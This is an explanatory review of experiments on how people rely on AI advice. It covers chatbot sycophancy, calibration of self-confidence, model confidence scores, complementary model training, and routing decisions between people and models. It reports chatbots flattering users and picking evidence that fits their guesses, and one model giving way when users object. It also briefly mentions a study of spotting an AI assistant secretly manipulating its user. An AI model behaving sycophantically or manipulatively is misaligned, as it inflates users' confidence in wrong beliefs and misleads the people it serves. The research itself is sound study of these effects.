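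Suppose there are 100 possible sequences of even numbers, and ten of them go up by 2. The broad rule allows all 100, and the narrow rule allows only those ten. Your guess is the narrow rule, but you think both are equally likely. An agreeable chatbot gives you an example that fits your guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If you assume it picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, the chance of seeing this one is 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad rule. The odds in favour of the narrow rule therefore rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and you are 91% sure. A second such example makes you 99% sure. If the chatbot had really picked at random from all 100, the first example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out your guess.

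All the examples follow the true rule, and your arithmetic is correct. Your only mistake is to assume that your guess didn't influence which examples you saw. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that perfect reasoners would, on average, get no closer to the truth this way, while each would become surer of their own guess. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar result from another mathematical model, in which a rational user becomes more and more convinced of bolder and bolder versions of an initial hunch.

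Batista and Griffiths then gave the puzzle to 557 people, who worked with different versions of GPT-5.1. Each person started with the sequence 2, 4, 6, then saw two more sequences and revised their guess after each one.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to praise the person | 11.8% |
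| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did much worse than people who saw random examples, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with explicitly sycophantic versions. But the most direct test of the theory, which compared examples chosen to fit people's guesses with examples chosen to contradict them, found no significant difference. Contradiction may have helped less than expected because one counterexample can suggest another narrow rule. Someone who guessed "up by 2" and then sees 2, 8, 14 may switch to "up by the same amount each time". Random sequences vary in more ways. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses), so its advantage may be somewhat overstated.

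Telling the chatbot to praise people did not reduce their chance of finding the rule. Similarly, in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had different effects on how extreme people's attitudes were only when they offered facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than flattery did. Removing only the compliments might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant to use without making it less misleading.

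### Do people want more agreement?

Naveed and Fain tested whether people like sycophancy in everyday tasks. They had 200 people use GPT-5.4-mini to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others use it to get feedback on emails they had written. The model came in four versions: ordinary, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, and "objective", which was instructed to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful.

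People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, which another AI model graded. However, the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed moderate differences.

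The experiments seem to disagree about whether people prefer sycophancy, but they compared it with different things.

| | Agreeing chatbot compared with | What people preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rathje and colleagues | One that challenged their views | The agreeing one |
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproved of their actions | The agreeing one |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No significant difference |
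| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one, slightly |

In the last comparison, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). People seem to dislike opposition more than they want extra agreement. An ordinary chatbot already agrees with them a good deal, and making it agree more gains little.

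People can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, and much higher on uncritical agreement. But people can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without thinking it is wrong to. Rathje and colleagues' participants could presumably tell that the chatbot agreed with them, yet they still considered it unbiased. Worrying about sycophancy did not seem to change its effect either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot influenced people who named sycophancy as a major drawback of AI about as much as it influenced those who didn't.

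### Are chatbots becoming less sycophantic?

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public outcry over its sycophancy. Milder sycophancy has been more persistent. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, newer models have not been significantly more or less sycophantic on this measure. The measure covers only a chatbot's first reply, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced but gives way when the user objects, as GPT-5.4-mini often did.

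Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer sycophantic chatbots and return to them. Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic, because their participants did not want a more sycophantic chatbot than the one they had. Both could be right, since a company may gain nothing by making its chatbot more agreeable and still lose users by making it less so. The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective version suggest that a less agreeable chatbot could lose users even when it is instructed to be respectful.

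According to Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that users can make a chatbot's replies less sycophantic by turning their statements into questions. For example, "Was I wrong to leave early?" gives the chatbot less to agree with than "I was right to leave early."

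## Whether knowing one's own errors changes reliance

People who don't know where they go wrong may never think to ask a model "Was I wrong to leave early?", because asking requires some doubt that they were right. If this lack of self-knowledge causes poor reliance, people who judge themselves well should gain more from a model, and people who learn to judge themselves better should start to rely on it better. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly consistent, though mostly correlational. Experiments on the second are fewer and harder to interpret, and one suggests that working with a model can damage self-knowledge.

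### Who gains from AI help

Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested the first prediction in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2026), where the letters stand for ability, beliefs and calibration. Martin, a co-author, describes the experiment in a follow-up, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). Online participants looked at photographs and gave the probability that the person in each one was over 21. The researchers measured ability as the share of answers a participant got right without help, and calibration as the gap between that share and the participant's average confidence. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 70% of the time has a gap of 10 points.

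Randomly chosen participants then had an AI's help with a separate set of photographs. People with lower ability gained more from it because they had more mistakes to correct. Among people of equal ability, those with a smaller gap gained more.

Martin found the same pattern among the 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. After he converted each probability they gave into a yes-or-no diagnosis, their average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.49 points more accuracy from the AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less than others who were equally well calibrated.

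When Martin left calibration out of the analysis, the link between accuracy and gain shrank to 0.34 points and fell just short of statistical significance. These figures imply that radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate were also about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated (0.35 / 0.49). Skilled radiologists have fewer mistakes for an AI to correct, but they also have a better idea of how good they are, and these two effects on their gain partly cancel.

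Neither study manipulated calibration, so well-calibrated people may have gained more for some other reason, such as taking more care. The link among radiologists was also no longer statistically significant when Martin used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. This is a problem for the thesis, because people need to know which of their answers are weak, and good calibration on average is little evidence that they do. Both analyses used overall accuracy, so they can't show whether good calibration reduces over-reliance, under-reliance or both.

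### People who overestimate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) did measure the two separately. It studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate how good they are. Its 249 online participants read short arguments and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as which of four statements would most strengthen it. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions.

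After the first six questions, participants guessed how many of their final answers were right. The table groups them by how that guess compared with their score. The first two rows show how often people made the wrong choice after a disagreement, converted from the rate of right choices that He and colleagues report.

| | Underestimated their score | Guessed it exactly | Overestimated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
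| Under-reliance: kept a wrong answer when the AI was right (arithmetic) | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Over-reliance: dropped a right answer when the AI was wrong (arithmetic) | 33% | 59% | 73% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves under-rely on AI. In their data, these people also over-relied on it more than those who underestimated themselves. But the over-reliance figures rest on very few cases. The AI was wrong on only two questions in six, and people could over-rely only if they had first got one of those two right, so many had one chance or none. If the researchers gave people with no chance the worst score, weaker participants would look more easily misled than they were. The overestimators appear to have followed wrong advice far more readily than right advice, which is hard to believe unless something like this happened.

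The under-reliance result has a bigger problem, because rejecting good advice can itself make someone an overestimator. Suppose two people each start with three right answers out of six, the AI offers each of them corrections to two mistakes, and both guess that they finished with four right. The one who accepted the corrections scored five and so underestimated herself, while the one who rejected them scored three and so overestimated himself. They differed only in their use of the advice, not in their opinion of their own performance, so the comparison can't show that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance.

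He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments. About half the participants took a tutorial between the first six questions and another six. In the tutorial, they answered four more questions, then saw the right answers and an explanation of any mistake. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial showed participants its mistakes as well. The table shows the results for people whose first guess had been wrong.

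| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimators (50 people): under-reliance | 76% | 64% |
| Overestimators: over-reliance | 71% | 48% |
| Underestimators (37 people): under-reliance | 32% | 55% |
| Underestimators: over-reliance | 28% | 70% |

The overestimators improved on both measures, though not by enough to meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The underestimators got significantly worse on both. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led them to overestimate their own ability, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them reluctant to rely on it. Either could explain why they rejected more good advice, but not why they also accepted more bad advice.

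Luck is a simpler explanation. People who scored better than they expected on six questions had probably been lucky, and those who scored worse unlucky, so both groups would tend to move back towards the average on the next six even without a tutorial. The same explanation applies to the improvement in people's guesses, which were off by an average of 1.7 questions before the tutorial and 1.1 after it, because the researchers left out everyone whose first guess was exactly right. They found no significant difference in reliance or accuracy between all the participants who took the tutorial and all those who didn't.

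### Training people to judge their own confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran a cleaner test by randomly assigning people to receive the training or go without it, then comparing the two groups. Participants saw a person's age, job, education and a few other details and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right on 15 of 20 cases.

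The researchers measured calibration by grouping each participant's answers by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy within each group. Suppose someone feels 90% sure of ten answers and gets six right, a gap of 30 points. They feel 60% sure of another ten and also get six right, so there is no gap. Their calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 15 points.

In the first study, with 94 people and no training, those with larger calibration errors had higher rates of both under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). But when the AI's advice was wrong, Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance, even if the person had already chosen that answer. People who know less make more of these mistakes whatever they think of the AI, so the correlations may partly reflect ability.

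The second study involved no AI and compared three kinds of training with a control group, using 241 people. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Another could bet coins on each answer. The third group began with 20 practice cases, where they saw the right answer each time and learned whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

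Imagining being wrong and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found imagining being wrong more demanding. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than either improved group did. This supports the idea that people with poor self-knowledge don't realise it, and it suggests that few of them would volunteer for training.

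The third study tested whether better calibration changes how people use advice. Of its 117 participants, 57 practised with feedback and the rest had no training. Everyone then judged 20 cases with the AI, which also displayed its confidence level. The training improved accuracy and reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance. Trained people did not switch to the AI's answer significantly more often overall, but when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's.

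This is the best evidence that self-knowledge changes reliance, but the training may also have taught people about incomes. They practised on 20 extra cases and saw the answers, and in the second study the same practice made people more accurate without any AI. People who start with fewer wrong answers have fewer to keep, so they score lower on the researchers' measure of under-reliance. A control group that saw the same 20 answers, but no information about its own confidence, would separate the two effects. Trained people were also more likely to follow the more confident side, which is harder to explain by extra knowledge alone.

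The lack of an effect on over-reliance is weak evidence that training can't reduce it. The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 cases, so each person had few chances to over-rely, and a study of this size could easily have missed an improvement.

### A biased model that people mostly ignored

Even well-trained users may not realise that they share a particular bias with a model. Von Felten and colleagues came closest to testing this. In their experiment on distinguishing colds, influenza and dengue fever, one of the two models diagnosed dengue too often, as people prone to base rate neglect would also be expected to do.

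Each participant judged 60 fictitious patients with each model. The researchers chose the patients so that both models were right exactly half the time, which means that people could not prefer one for its accuracy. These are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, worked out from the paper's averages:

| | Biased model | Balanced model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reliance (arithmetic) | 88% | 45% |
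| Over-reliance (arithmetic) | 25% | 42% |

People followed the biased model less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. If sharing a bias made a model more persuasive, we would expect the opposite. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that the model kept diagnosing dengue and stopped listening to it.

Even so, their diagnoses moved towards the model's bias. According to the paper's regression, participants using the biased model chose dengue about 0.7 times as often as a cold before seeing its advice and 1.1 times as often afterwards. With the balanced model, the ratio fell from about 0.6 to 0.5. People rarely switched to the biased model's answer, but when they did, the answer was usually dengue, so even a few switches shifted the overall ratio.

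Over the 60 patients, participants' first answers, given before they saw the model's advice on each patient, also shifted toward dengue with the biased model and away from it with the balanced model. Measures of reliance miss this effect because they record only what people do after seeing advice. By the end, a person may agree with the model on dengue because they have picked up its bias.

The researchers conclude that the two biases compounded. This is true of participants' average answers, but the main analysis did not compare people who neglected base rates from the start with people who didn't, so we can't say whether the biased model did more harm to those who already shared its bias. The researchers found little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start. Participants had more trouble with the difference between colds and influenza, where the biased model had less effect. The biased model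 may therefore have introduced a new bias more than it strengthened an existing one.

Their drift towards dengue was not clearly irrational either. A person who repeatedly sees a tool diagnose dengue might reasonably conclude that the disease is common among these patients. That would have been partly right, because although the researchers told participants that dengue was very rare, they drew the patients from data with equal numbers of all three diseases.

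### Confidence borrowed from a model

Many models give a confidence level with their advice, which can help people who don't know where their own answers are weak. If a model's confidence is high mostly when it is right, these people can accept its high-confidence advice and reject the rest, and they will then accept more corrections than mistakes.

An AI's stated confidence helps people only if it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI whose confidence scores were sometimes well calibrated and sometimes not. Advice with well-calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%, while advice with miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%, which was barely distinguishable from no gain. When the scores were miscalibrated, people over-relied on wrong advice given with high confidence and under-relied on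 right advice given with low confidence.

But accurate confidence scores aren't always better than none. In the first of Ma and colleagues' studies, participants who saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence over-relied less but under-relied more than those who didn't, and the two groups were about equally accurate. When the AI was unsure, it was right 60% of the time, probably not much less often than the participants were. People who ignored its advice in those cases would have missed about one correction for every mistake they avoided.

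A model's stated confidence can also change how sure people feel of their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make three rounds of 40 income predictions, with an AI in the second round and alone in the other two. The AI was right 80% of the time and, on average, 80% confident. On their own, participants were right only 64% of the time, and this hardly changed between rounds.

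In the second round, participants' confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's advice on the case, so they were not just copying the number on the screen. The shift partly persisted in the third round, when the AI was gone. It also happened when participants only watched the AI make decisions. When participants got feedback on each answer, the shift was weaker, and there was no clear sign of it in the third round.

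The researchers had no group that went through all three rounds without an AI, so practice may explain some of this. But people's confidence tended to move toward the AI's, whether they began above or below it, which doesn't look like ordinary practice. The shift could partly be chance, as with the guesses in He and colleagues' study, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme the second time. However, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's shrank just as the AI appeared, which suggests that the AI played a part.

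Whether this kind of borrowing helps depends on how confident people are at first. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and feels 72% sure on average. If the AI raises their confidence to 78%, their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 14. If they had felt 90% sure and the AI had lowered their confidence to 82%, their overconfidence would have shrunk from 26 points to 18. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse.

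Participants' confidence also became a poorer guide to their ability. In the first round, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in later rounds confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy. The initial correlation was weak, so the drop could be partly due to chance.

A hypothetical example shows why it would matter if people lost their sense of which answers they are likely to get wrong. A person answers 100 questions. They feel 90% sure on half of them and get 45 right, and feel 50% sure on the other half and get 25 right. A model is right 80% of the time on both halves. If the person keeps their own answer when sure and takes the model's when unsure, they score 45 + 40 = 85, which beats their own 70 and the model's 80. Now suppose that after weeks with the model they feel about 80% sure of everything. They know as much about the subject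 as before, but they can no longer tell which half they need help with. They score 70 if they always keep their own answer, 80 if they always follow the model, and 75 if they follow it on a random half.

This is an extreme case, because Li and colleagues mainly tracked each person's average confidence, not whether the person's confidence still varied sensibly from question to question. The case also requires the model's confidence to affect the person's first answers, as it seems to have in the experiment.

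Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration under-relied more (a correlation of 0.34) and over-relied less (−0.23), and their final answers were less accurate. This fits the idea that overconfident people ignore advice of all kinds. The lower over-reliance seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that badly calibrated people over-relied more. But Li and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of all cases in which someone dropped a right answer, so people who were seldom right had fewer chances to over-rely.

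For other participants, a rule automatically chose either the person's answer or the AI's, whichever came with more confidence. Under this rule, poor calibration was associated with more mistakes of both kinds, especially choosing a person's confident wrong answer over the AI's right one.

An AI that understated its confidence might make overconfident people less sure of themselves. But according to Fregosi and colleagues, misstated confidence makes advice much less useful, and people reject even correct advice when the AI seems unsure. Developers may therefore face a trade-off between helping people with a decision and teaching them how accurate their own judgment is.

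Good results from a model can also lead people to overrate their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. Experience doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them. Using AI on just two tasks made their estimates worse and made them more likely to use it again.

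### Seeing one's own bias in a model

People readily accept that someone with a bias should seek outside advice, at least when the bias is someone else's. *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable*, a 2023 conference poster by Wang and Dietvorst, reported three preregistered studies with 2,411 people. Participants considered a doctor making a diagnosis, a judge passing sentence or someone grading essays for a prize. The researchers described the person, the AI, both or neither as biased, and asked whether the person should consult the AI. In the first two rows, higher numbers mean more opposition, and 3.5 is neutral.

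| | Neither biased | Only the person biased | Only the AI biased | Both biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition to the doctor consulting AI (1 to 6) | 2.91 | 2.36 | 3.93 | 3.16 |
| Opposition to the judge consulting AI (1 to 6) | 4.10 | 2.69 | 4.83 | 3.28 |
| Chose to have the grader consult AI | 55% | 73% | 44% | 49% |

Support for consulting the AI was strongest when only the person was biased. Participants slightly favoured a biased doctor or judge consulting a biased AI, but were evenly split on whether a biased essay grader should. Perhaps they hoped the two biases would differ. The poster doesn't specify whether the biases were in the same direction. If they were, the AI would mostly confirm the person's mistakes.

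So people don't object in principle to a complementary model correcting a biased person. But the researchers told participants who was biased, and it was never the participants themselves. Because of the bias blind spot, a judge who agrees that biased judges should consult an AI may not think this applies to her.

A model that copies a person's bias might change that person's mind. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* tested this directly and provides the strongest evidence against the idea that similar models only hide people's errors. Carey Morewedge, one of the researchers, describes nine experiments in which participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant facts, such as a star rating or the number of trips, along with an irrelevant detail, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested the host's race. They then saw a summary of either their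 own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant detail had influenced the ratings they were shown.

In some cases, participants were shown their own ratings falsely labeled as an algorithm's. They still saw more bias in these than in ratings labeled as their own, so the label alone made a difference. They saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions. The tendency to see more bias in the algorithm than in oneself also appeared among members of the disadvantaged group, such as women judging the influence of gender. It was strongest in people with the largest bias blind spots, who presumably have the most to learn. When participants could correct the ratings, the ones they attributed to an algorithm ended up less biased than the ones they attributed to themselves.

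But the researchers had told participants which irrelevant detail to look for. Someone who doesn't suspect that hosts' names affect their choices might look through the same summary and notice nothing.

It is also unclear how much people learned about themselves. According to Morewedge, seeing bias in an algorithm is less threatening than seeing it in oneself, and people tend to blame the algorithm even when it learned from their own choices. That may be why the participants were willing to correct it. But a manager who blames a biased hiring program and fixes it could still make the same biased choices at the next interview. To test this, researchers would need to measure people's own decisions again after they corrected the algorithm's.

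## Designing teams so that complementary advice is used

Correcting a biased hiring program may leave the manager's own judgement as biased as before. An organisation that can't easily change its people can still change which cases the model gets right, how people see its advice, or who makes the final decision. Any such change should be judged by how it affects how often people follow advice that contradicts their own view, both when that advice is right and when it is wrong. Many changes make people follow both kinds more often or both less often, which does little for a team that needs people to tell right advice from wrong.

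### Training a model to be right where people are wrong

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models for the accuracy of the whole team instead. In outline, the training works like this:

1. Collect cases with known answers, together with the answers people gave.
2. For each case, let the system make a prediction and decide whether to ask a person, depending on how much the person's answer is likely to help.
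3. Score the team's final answer instead of the model's.
4. Adjust the predictions and the rule for asking so that the team's score improves, and repeat.

A model can be trained with a small penalty for mistakes on cases that a person would have handled well anyway, so that training focuses on the cases people find hard. Wilder and colleagues tested this method on a scientific task and a medical one, and teams of people and models did better than either alone.

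In an invented example, a person gets 57 of 60 easy cases right and 20 of 40 hard ones, or 77 of 100 in total. A simple model can't learn to handle both kinds well, so the developer has to choose which kind to favor.

| | Trained for its own accuracy | Trained for the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cases right, out of 60 | 57 | 42 |
| Hard cases right, out of 40 | 24 | 34 |
| Model alone | 81 | 76 |
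| Person decides easy cases, model decides hard ones | 81 | 91 |

In the example, the model that is worse by itself makes a much better team, but this depends on the model being too simple to learn everything. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the research, training for the team matters most for such models. With larger models, it brought modest gains or none, though it never did harm. We should therefore expect a smaller benefit with today's large models than in the example.

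The score of 91 also assumes that nobody can overrule the division of labour. Suppose the person sees the model's advice on all 100 cases and accepts a share r of the advice they disagree with, regardless of whether it is right. As in the earlier 100-case example, the gain is r times the difference in accuracy between the model and the person. The person scores 77 + 4r with the model trained for its own accuracy and 77 − r with the one trained for the team, so the "complementary" model slightly lowers the score. Showing its advice only on hard cases raises the score to 77 + 14r, because the model gets 34 of those cases right and the person gets 20.

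A developer could also weight each correction during training by how likely people are to accept it. If people accept 60% of corrections when they feel unsure and 10% when they feel sure, corrections made when they feel unsure would count six times as much. The model might then stop learning to correct mistakes people feel sure about, which are the ones they are least likely to find on their own.

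*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) avoids the problem of rejected advice by sending each decision to either a person or the AI. It extends this routing from classifying cases to choosing actions, such as treatments, and to teams of several people with different strengths. It also deals with records in which people always took the same action in a certain kind of case, so the outcomes of the alternatives are unknown.

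The opposite approach is to make a model behave like its user, in the hope that people will accept more of its advice. People took more advice from the human-like aid in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, which gives this approach some support. But neither Bao and colleagues nor Suraci and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm that behaved like them.

Resemblance also limits how much the model can help. A perfect copy of someone's habits would repeat all their systematic errors and correct only their slips, such as a wrong answer at the end of a long shift. It may be better for the model to share the user's priorities but not their mistakes. Park and colleagues' participants often chose to consult an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, so users might be more willing to consider a correction if the model explains it in terms of what they care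 about. This is worth testing on questions with right answers.

### Showing advice only after a disagreement

A person who has to record a judgement before seeing the advice can't simply copy it. If the computer then shows its advice only when it disagrees with that judgement, the person also spends no time reading advice that agrees. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

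In the main experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the advice beside the photographs, and 40 with advice only when it contradicted the answer they had just given. The table shows their final errors.

| Errors per 100 decisions | Advice beside the photographs | Advice only on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right, person wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Model wrong, person followed its visible advice | 2.1 | 0.9 |
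| Model wrong, person made the same mistake and saw no advice | | 1.9 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 7.7 | 6.8 |

People who saw the model's advice only when it disagreed with them accepted 59% of the correct opposing advice and 16% of the incorrect opposing advice. They were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone, but the difference between the two ways of showing advice was not significant.

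On the pairs the model got wrong, people did significantly worse when they saw its advice only after giving a different answer (38% wrong) than when the advice appeared beside the photographs (28%). Kokje and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes, since people got no advice when they made the same mistake as the model. That explanation seems incomplete. People's first answers, before any advice, were wrong on 26% of these pairs, and they would probably have made those mistakes in either condition. The rate then rose to 38% because some people gave up right answers. Each person saw only three such pairs per condition, so the percentages are rough.

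The design doesn't prevent false confirmation either. Participants knew that they would see advice only after a disagreement, so when none appeared, they could infer that the model agreed. The researchers measured participants' confidence only after disagreements, so we can't tell whether seeing no advice reassured them. In those cases, people felt surer when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

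Letting people ask for advice worked no better overall than always showing it. In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the model's answer, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They followed advice more when they had asked for it. When they hadn't asked, they avoided the model's mistakes but made more errors on the pairs it had judged correctly. This would happen if people asked only when they felt unsure, because the errors they felt sure about would go uncorrected.

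In a third experiment, people always saw the model's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict. On those pairs they agreed with the model less and made more errors.

### Reasons for the other answer, and a record of past disagreements

Hearing a model's reasons may help people tell good corrections from bad ones. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who heard a chatbot's argument instead of only its answer followed wrong advice more often, but the increase was much larger for right advice.

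A more cautious design shows people arguments for both possible answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment. They had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model, while those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Reading the arguments may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's own answer.

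An organisation could also show people who was right in past disagreements. Researchers do not seem to have tested this directly, though some experiments come close by telling people the right answers or a model's overall accuracy. In the 100-case example, the record would be 10 to 0 in favour of the similar model and 30 to 20 in favour of the complementary one. Someone who thought the complementary model was usually wrong when it disagreed could learn otherwise from these totals. But they still wouldn't know which 30 corrections to accept, and in Jones and colleagues' experiment, a good record made people easier to mislead the next time.

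A record of who was right, sorted by type of case, might be more useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had people and a model look for signs that an AI assistant was secretly manipulating its user. People noticed social tricks that the model missed, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, but they missed technical threats that the model detected, such as suspicious links. With such a record, people could rely on the model to judge links and on themselves to judge conversations. To build it, someone would first have to establish the right answers, including for cases where the person ignored the advice.

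### Letting the model's confidence decide who answers

If people can't tell when to accept advice, an organisation can take that choice away from them. It can use the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and have a person decide the other cases. This stops people from rejecting good corrections in the high-confidence cases, but it also stops them from catching the model's mistakes there.

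Xu and colleagues tested routing by confidence on 1,586 questions that covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 online workers supplied the human answers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the workers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Routing raised the score to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points.

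The gain was small partly because the model was wrong and people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, where people had the most to add, confidence-based routing failed because the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

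For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The table divides these questions by whether the model's main answer was right.

| | People alone | With the model's top two answers | Difference |
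| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. People did follow many wrong suggestions, but there is no sign that the suggestions made them less accurate on those questions. Their accuracy rose slightly, if it changed at all. They also gave no answer before seeing the suggestions, so these percentages don't measure how often people switched to the model's answer.

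When a model offered two suggestions, people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. The second could have served as a built-in opposing view, but listing an alternative may not be enough if people can see which answer the model prefers.

The researchers also had the model break questions into parts and give people the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with some tasks, such as questions about long texts, but not with detecting deception. A model that chooses which questions people answer can pass on its own blind spot. For example, when a conversation was about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

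### People who check a model's answers

Unlike a doctor with a second opinion, people who check AI output have to judge the model's answer itself. They may start with no view of their own except that the model is usually right. If they use another AI to help, it may share the weaknesses of the one they are checking.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Online raters and an AI fact-checker that searched the web for evidence each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote.

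Here, giving people the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. The overall gain was smaller than this difference of about 11 points because only 15% of the sentences went to people. The researchers chose the cut-off because it worked well on the same data, so it might do slightly less well on new sentences.

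They then tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to raters, who knew that it could be wrong. On the low-confidence sentences, the results fell into a clear pattern:

- Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference.
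- Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did best when it was right, at about 85%, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.
- Raters who saw only search results, or two opposing cases with different verdicts, did about as well as unassisted raters whether the AI was right or wrong.

Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict was the only kind of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The evidence can be good even when the AI's verdict is wrong, and raters who have to reach their own verdict have a reason to read it.

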